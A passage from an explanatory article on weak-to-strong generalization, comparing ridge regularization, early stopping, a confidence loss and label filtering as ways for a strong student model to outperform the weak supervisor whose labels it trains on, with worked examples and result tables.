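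For instance, suppose the target has average squares of 1 and 0.05 on components with eigenvalues 1 and 0.05, respectively, and the supervisor's error has an average square of 0.1 on each. The supervisor's total error is 0.2. A penalty of 0.1 reduces it to 0.124, while the best stopping time, near t = 2.6, reduces it to 0.131. The penalty does slightly better because the slow component contains both target and error, and a penalty filters components more gradually than early stopping does.

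The advantage of early stopping also shrinks when the eigenvalues are very far apart. In the earlier example based on Oliveira and Paquette's formulas, the target's eigenvalue is 10,000 times as large as the others. Replacing the time factor in their formula with the ridge factor gives a best error of about 0.00016, compared with about 0.0001 for early stopping. Both are far below the supervisor's error of about 0.0098.

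### Supervisors that used too small a penalty

The ridge calculation so far takes the supervisor's errors as given. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) derives them from the supervisor's training. In its linear model, the supervisor fits noisy correct labels with one ridge penalty, and the student fits the supervisor's labels with another. Both models use the same features, which all have equal variance. The supervisor's best penalty is σ²γ, where σ² is the noise variance and γ is the number of features per labelled example.

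Moniri and Hassani prove that the student can outperform the supervisor only if the supervisor's penalty was below this value. A supervisor with too small a penalty fits some of the noise, and the student can compensate by shrinking its answers. If the supervisor's penalty was already right or too large, more shrinkage makes the student's answers worse.

For example, suppose that the noise has a variance of 1, always answering zero has an error of 1 (errors here exclude the noise), and the supervisor has two labelled examples per feature. The supervisor's best penalty is then 0.5, but it uses 0.1 and has an error of 0.60. A student with unlimited weak labels can reduce this to 0.44 with a penalty of about 0.53, and any penalty below about 2.3 gives some improvement. The supervisor would have reached 0.41 with its best penalty.

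The number of weak labels matters too. When the student has fewer weak labels than features, it loses some of the information in the supervisor's answers. It may then need a penalty within a limited range to improve on the supervisor, or it may be unable to improve on it. In this example, a student with half as many weak labels as features cannot beat its supervisor, whatever the penalty.

This kind of gain may not carry over to classification. With unlimited weak labels, the best student in the example multiplies all the supervisor's answers by 0.65. That lowers the squared error but doesn't change any signs, so in binary classification the student's accuracy would equal the supervisor's and its PGR would be 0.

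Moniri and Hassani get a stronger result when the student can penalize some directions more than others. If its penalty suits the task, the student can beat even a supervisor that used the best uniform penalty. They suggest that a better architecture or more effective pretraining could provide such a penalty. This result is closer to the two-component example, in which the student gains because it suppresses the error more than the target. Changing the balance between directions can also change the sign of an answer, so accuracy could improve too.

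### Better scaling laws with ridge

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in their conference paper, *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, that the gain from ridge can be much larger than a constant factor. They study random feature models in which the supervisor and the student both have limited data and ridge penalties. They ask how fast each model's error falls as the supervisor gets more correct labels. If the error falls roughly like n^(−g), where n is the number of those labels, a larger exponent g means a better scaling law.

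In their models, the eigenvalues shrink as a power of their rank, so each model's penalty determines roughly how many components it fits. An overfitted supervisor has fitted too many components and picked up noise in the smaller ones. The student can improve the exponent only by fitting fewer components than its supervisor did.

For example, suppose the kth eigenvalue is k^(−2), the kth squared coefficient of the target is k^(−3), and both models have unlimited features. The supervisor has 10,000 noisy correct labels and the student has 10,000 weak ones. The next table compares a supervisor whose penalty is too small with a well-tuned student. It leaves out constants, so the numbers show only how the formulas scale.

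| | Supervisor | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge penalty | 0.004 | 22 |
| Components fitted | About 1,600 | About 22 |
| Error as n grows | n^(−0.2) | n^(−0.67) |
| Error at n = 10,000 | 0.16 | 0.002 |

The student would beat its supervisor's exponent with any penalty between the supervisor's own and roughly 1,600, although only values near 22 give the best exponent. In more extreme cases, the student still achieves the best possible exponent even though the supervisor's error does not shrink as the supervisor gets more data.

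However, Wu and colleagues prove that no student can improve the exponent if the supervisor is already optimally tuned, although a student could still lower the error by a constant factor. Their simulations in 20,000 dimensions closely matched the predicted errors for supervisors with and without optimal tuning.

In these results, the student sometimes has to be narrower than the supervisor, so it is not always "strong" in the usual sense. This happens when the supervisor has mainly fitted noise and the student has an extremely large number of weak labels. A penalty that doesn't grow with the data then becomes irrelevant, so the student has to be restricted by having fewer features. A wider student can improve the exponent when most of the supervisor's error comes from missing part of the target, even if the supervisor trained on correct, noise-free labels.

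Wu and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work on linear regression without a penalty, in which a student could reduce the error but not improve the scaling law. They note that their analysis does not directly cover early stopping, although early stopping is generally connected with regularization. Their results therefore show that a student trained to convergence can keep a large gain, but not whether it would have done better by stopping early.

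A student can also preserve its gain at convergence without a penalty. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the supervisor and student are linear models with the same features, and both train to exact convergence without a ridge penalty. The student can still outperform the supervisor, depending on the number of weak labels. Limiting the dataset can thus partly replace a penalty, as it does in Wu and Sahai's theory of students that fit every label.

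### OpenAI's trials of standard methods

Burns and colleagues tried several common forms of regularization in preliminary experiments on weakly supervised language models.

- Stronger weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training.
- Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network at each step.
- Low-rank updates, which EleutherAI also used, at several ranks.
- Weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the model's weights.
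- A noise-robust loss, designed to reduce the influence of wrong labels.

None of these significantly improved on ordinary finetuning. Training a linear classifier on the frozen network before finetuning all of it, a method meant to protect pretrained features, did not help either.

Burns and colleagues note that they did not fully tune each of these methods, so some might work with better settings. They also suggest that regularization could matter more where a strong model can fit the weak labels well, whereas their own students were poor at imitating weak supervisors.

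The design of the trials may also have hidden a benefit. In the two-component example, the advantage of a penalty appears only well after the best stopping time. If language models behave similarly, comparing after two epochs against a baseline that already used weak-label stopping could miss the main benefit. This can't fully explain the result, though, because students with large compute gaps were already losing accuracy during those runs, and an effective penalty should have prevented some of that loss.

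Weight decay also corresponds only loosely to the ridge penalty in the theory. The theoretical student starts with an output of zero, so pulling its weights towards zero keeps it near its starting point. A pretrained language model starts with useful weights that are far from zero, and pulling them towards zero could erase what it learned in pretraining. A closer equivalent would penalize the distance from the pretrained weights, as in the model of Somerstep and colleagues.

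Training may also have been too short for weight decay to have much effect. In a common version, each update shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay strength. With a learning rate of 0.00001, a decay strength of 0.1 and 1,000 updates, the total shrinkage is about 0.1%. These settings are illustrative, since Burns and colleagues do not report the strengths they tried.

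Low-rank updates can fail for a different reason. They limit the form of the changes to each layer but not their size. If the supervisor's errors follow a simple rule, such as giving the wrong answer to every long prompt, a low-rank update may be enough to learn it.

### A partial success with the confidence loss

One change to the objective did reduce the decline on language tasks. Burns and colleagues' auxiliary confidence loss replaces each weak label with a mixture of the label and the student's own answer:

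training target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's answer

The student's answer is rounded to 0 or 1, with the cutoff set so that half the examples in each batch count as "yes". This keeps the student from giving the same answer to everything. The weight α starts at zero and rises over the first 20% of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.1, but a student with α = 0.75 currently answers "yes". Ordinary finetuning would push the student's probability towards 0.1. The confidence loss pushes it towards 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.775, so the student can keep disagreeing without a growing penalty. In principle, the disagreement could last until convergence.

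At large compute gaps, this loss cut the advantage of oracle stopping over weak-label stopping from 15 PGR points to about 5. This comparison of two stopping rules does not show how accurate the student would be after much longer training.

The confidence loss may change the solution the student converges to, as a ridge penalty does, or it may only slow the decline. At α = 0.75, the weak labels have a quarter of their usual weight. If the student's own answers added nothing useful, the weak labels would need roughly four times as many updates to influence it as much. An experiment of fixed length would then show less imitation, even if the student would adopt the same errors with more training.

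The loss could also preserve answers from early in training. Once α exceeds 0.5, the target usually favors the student's current answer, even when the weak label disagrees. For the largest students, α reaches 0.5 after about 13% of the run. If their accuracy is near its peak by then, the loss would help preserve the answers they give at that point, including some wrong ones. It would then combine regularization with a form of early stopping, although updates on other examples could still change an answer.

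### Filtering the labels before training

Shi and colleagues address overfitting by changing the training data instead of penalizing the student. The first stage trains the student only on questions that the supervisor answers consistently over ten attempts. The second stage adds back the discarded questions that the trained student answers consistently, then trains a fresh copy of the original strong model on the combined set. Their experiments used 7,000 grade-school math questions and 6,000 questions from the harder MATH dataset.

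The second stage is meant to recover difficult questions that filtering removes. On MATH, stricter filtering reduced the average difficulty of the remaining questions from 3.48 to 2.66 on a scale of 1 to 5. When Shi and colleagues kept only questions on which all ten answers agreed, the Llama student scored 22.6%, below its supervisor's 23.8%. Filtering removed wrong labels but also left the student with less practice on harder problems.

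The next table gives accuracy in percent. It includes a smaller test with a 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor on SciQ, the science dataset that OpenAI also used.

| Student and task | Supervisor | Ordinary finetuning | First stage | Second stage | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, grade-school | 74.80 | 75.20 | 80.28 | 81.50 | 80.36 |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 23.8 | 27.2 | 34.4 | 35.2 | 33.2 |
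| DeepSeek 67B, grade-school | 48.36 | 62.39 | 71.11 | 72.94 | 75.66 |
| DeepSeek 67B, MATH | 11.4 | 16.8 | 21.2 | 21.8 | 19.6 |
| Qwen 7B, SciQ | 83.8 | 87.3 | 87.7 | 87.9 | 90.0 |
| Qwen 14B, SciQ | 83.8 | 88.6 | 89.4 | 89.7 | 93.5 |

The first stage accounts for most of the improvement in mathematics. The second stage's further gain is less certain, because each mathematics score is the best result from several filtering thresholds and the MATH test has only 500 questions. Llama's rise from 34.4% to 35.2% is a difference of four questions. A check on about 5,000 MATH questions gives stronger evidence of a gain, with DeepSeek's best score rising from 19.96% after the first stage to 21.3% after the second.

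The gains on SciQ are much smaller, at about 1 point or less. This fits OpenAI's results with a similar method, in which Burns and colleagues trained students on only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were around 60% accurate, but stopped helping at around 70% to 80%. The supervisor's accuracy on SciQ was 83.8%. Label accuracy can't be the whole explanation, however, since filtering also helped on grade-school mathematics, where the Llama student's supervisor scored 74.8%.

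Shi and colleagues attribute the improvement to reduced overfitting, but they report only final accuracy, which for the full grade-school dataset means accuracy after about 110 updates. Their results therefore support the claim that cleaner data raises accuracy, but they don't show that it prevents accuracy from declining as training continues.

A consistency check removes mistakes that the supervisor makes only some of the time, but keeps its repeated mistakes. Those are the most likely to follow a rule, so with longer training a student could still learn them from the filtered data.

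### Comparing the two methods at convergence

Researchers could separate the effects of early stopping from those of regularization by training a regularized and an unregularized student to convergence and comparing their accuracy throughout training. Both students should start from the same pretrained weights and see the same weak labels in the same order, with a constant learning rate. Neither Burns and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues ran this comparison.

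The unregularized student would first have to show a peak and a clear decline. The regularized student's curve could then distinguish between several explanations.

| Regularized student | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Levels off well above the unregularized student's final accuracy | Regularization preserves a gain at convergence |
| Declines to the same final accuracy, but later | Regularization only delays imitation, so stopping still matters |
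| Never declines, but never reaches the unregularized student's peak | Regularization prevents the decline at the cost of useful learning |
| Follows almost the same curve | The method or its strength has little effect |

Plotting accuracy against agreement with the supervisor would help show whether regularization only slows training. If it does, the regularized and unregularized students should have about the same accuracy at the same level of agreement, even though they reach that level after different numbers of updates.

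The regularized group should include the confidence loss and a penalty on distance from the pretrained weights, tested at several strengths. One version of the confidence loss could raise α much later in training. If the student's final accuracy were then lower, this would suggest that much of the loss's benefit depends on when it starts to protect the student's answers. Training on Shi and colleagues' filtered data could provide another comparison, with the same number of updates for every student.

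The researchers could keep memorization out of the results by continually supplying new weak labels, since the supervisor can label any number of questions. They should choose the penalty and the stopping time on other tasks with known correct answers, then test both choices on a new task. Otherwise, the method with more settings to try would have more chances to look good by luck.
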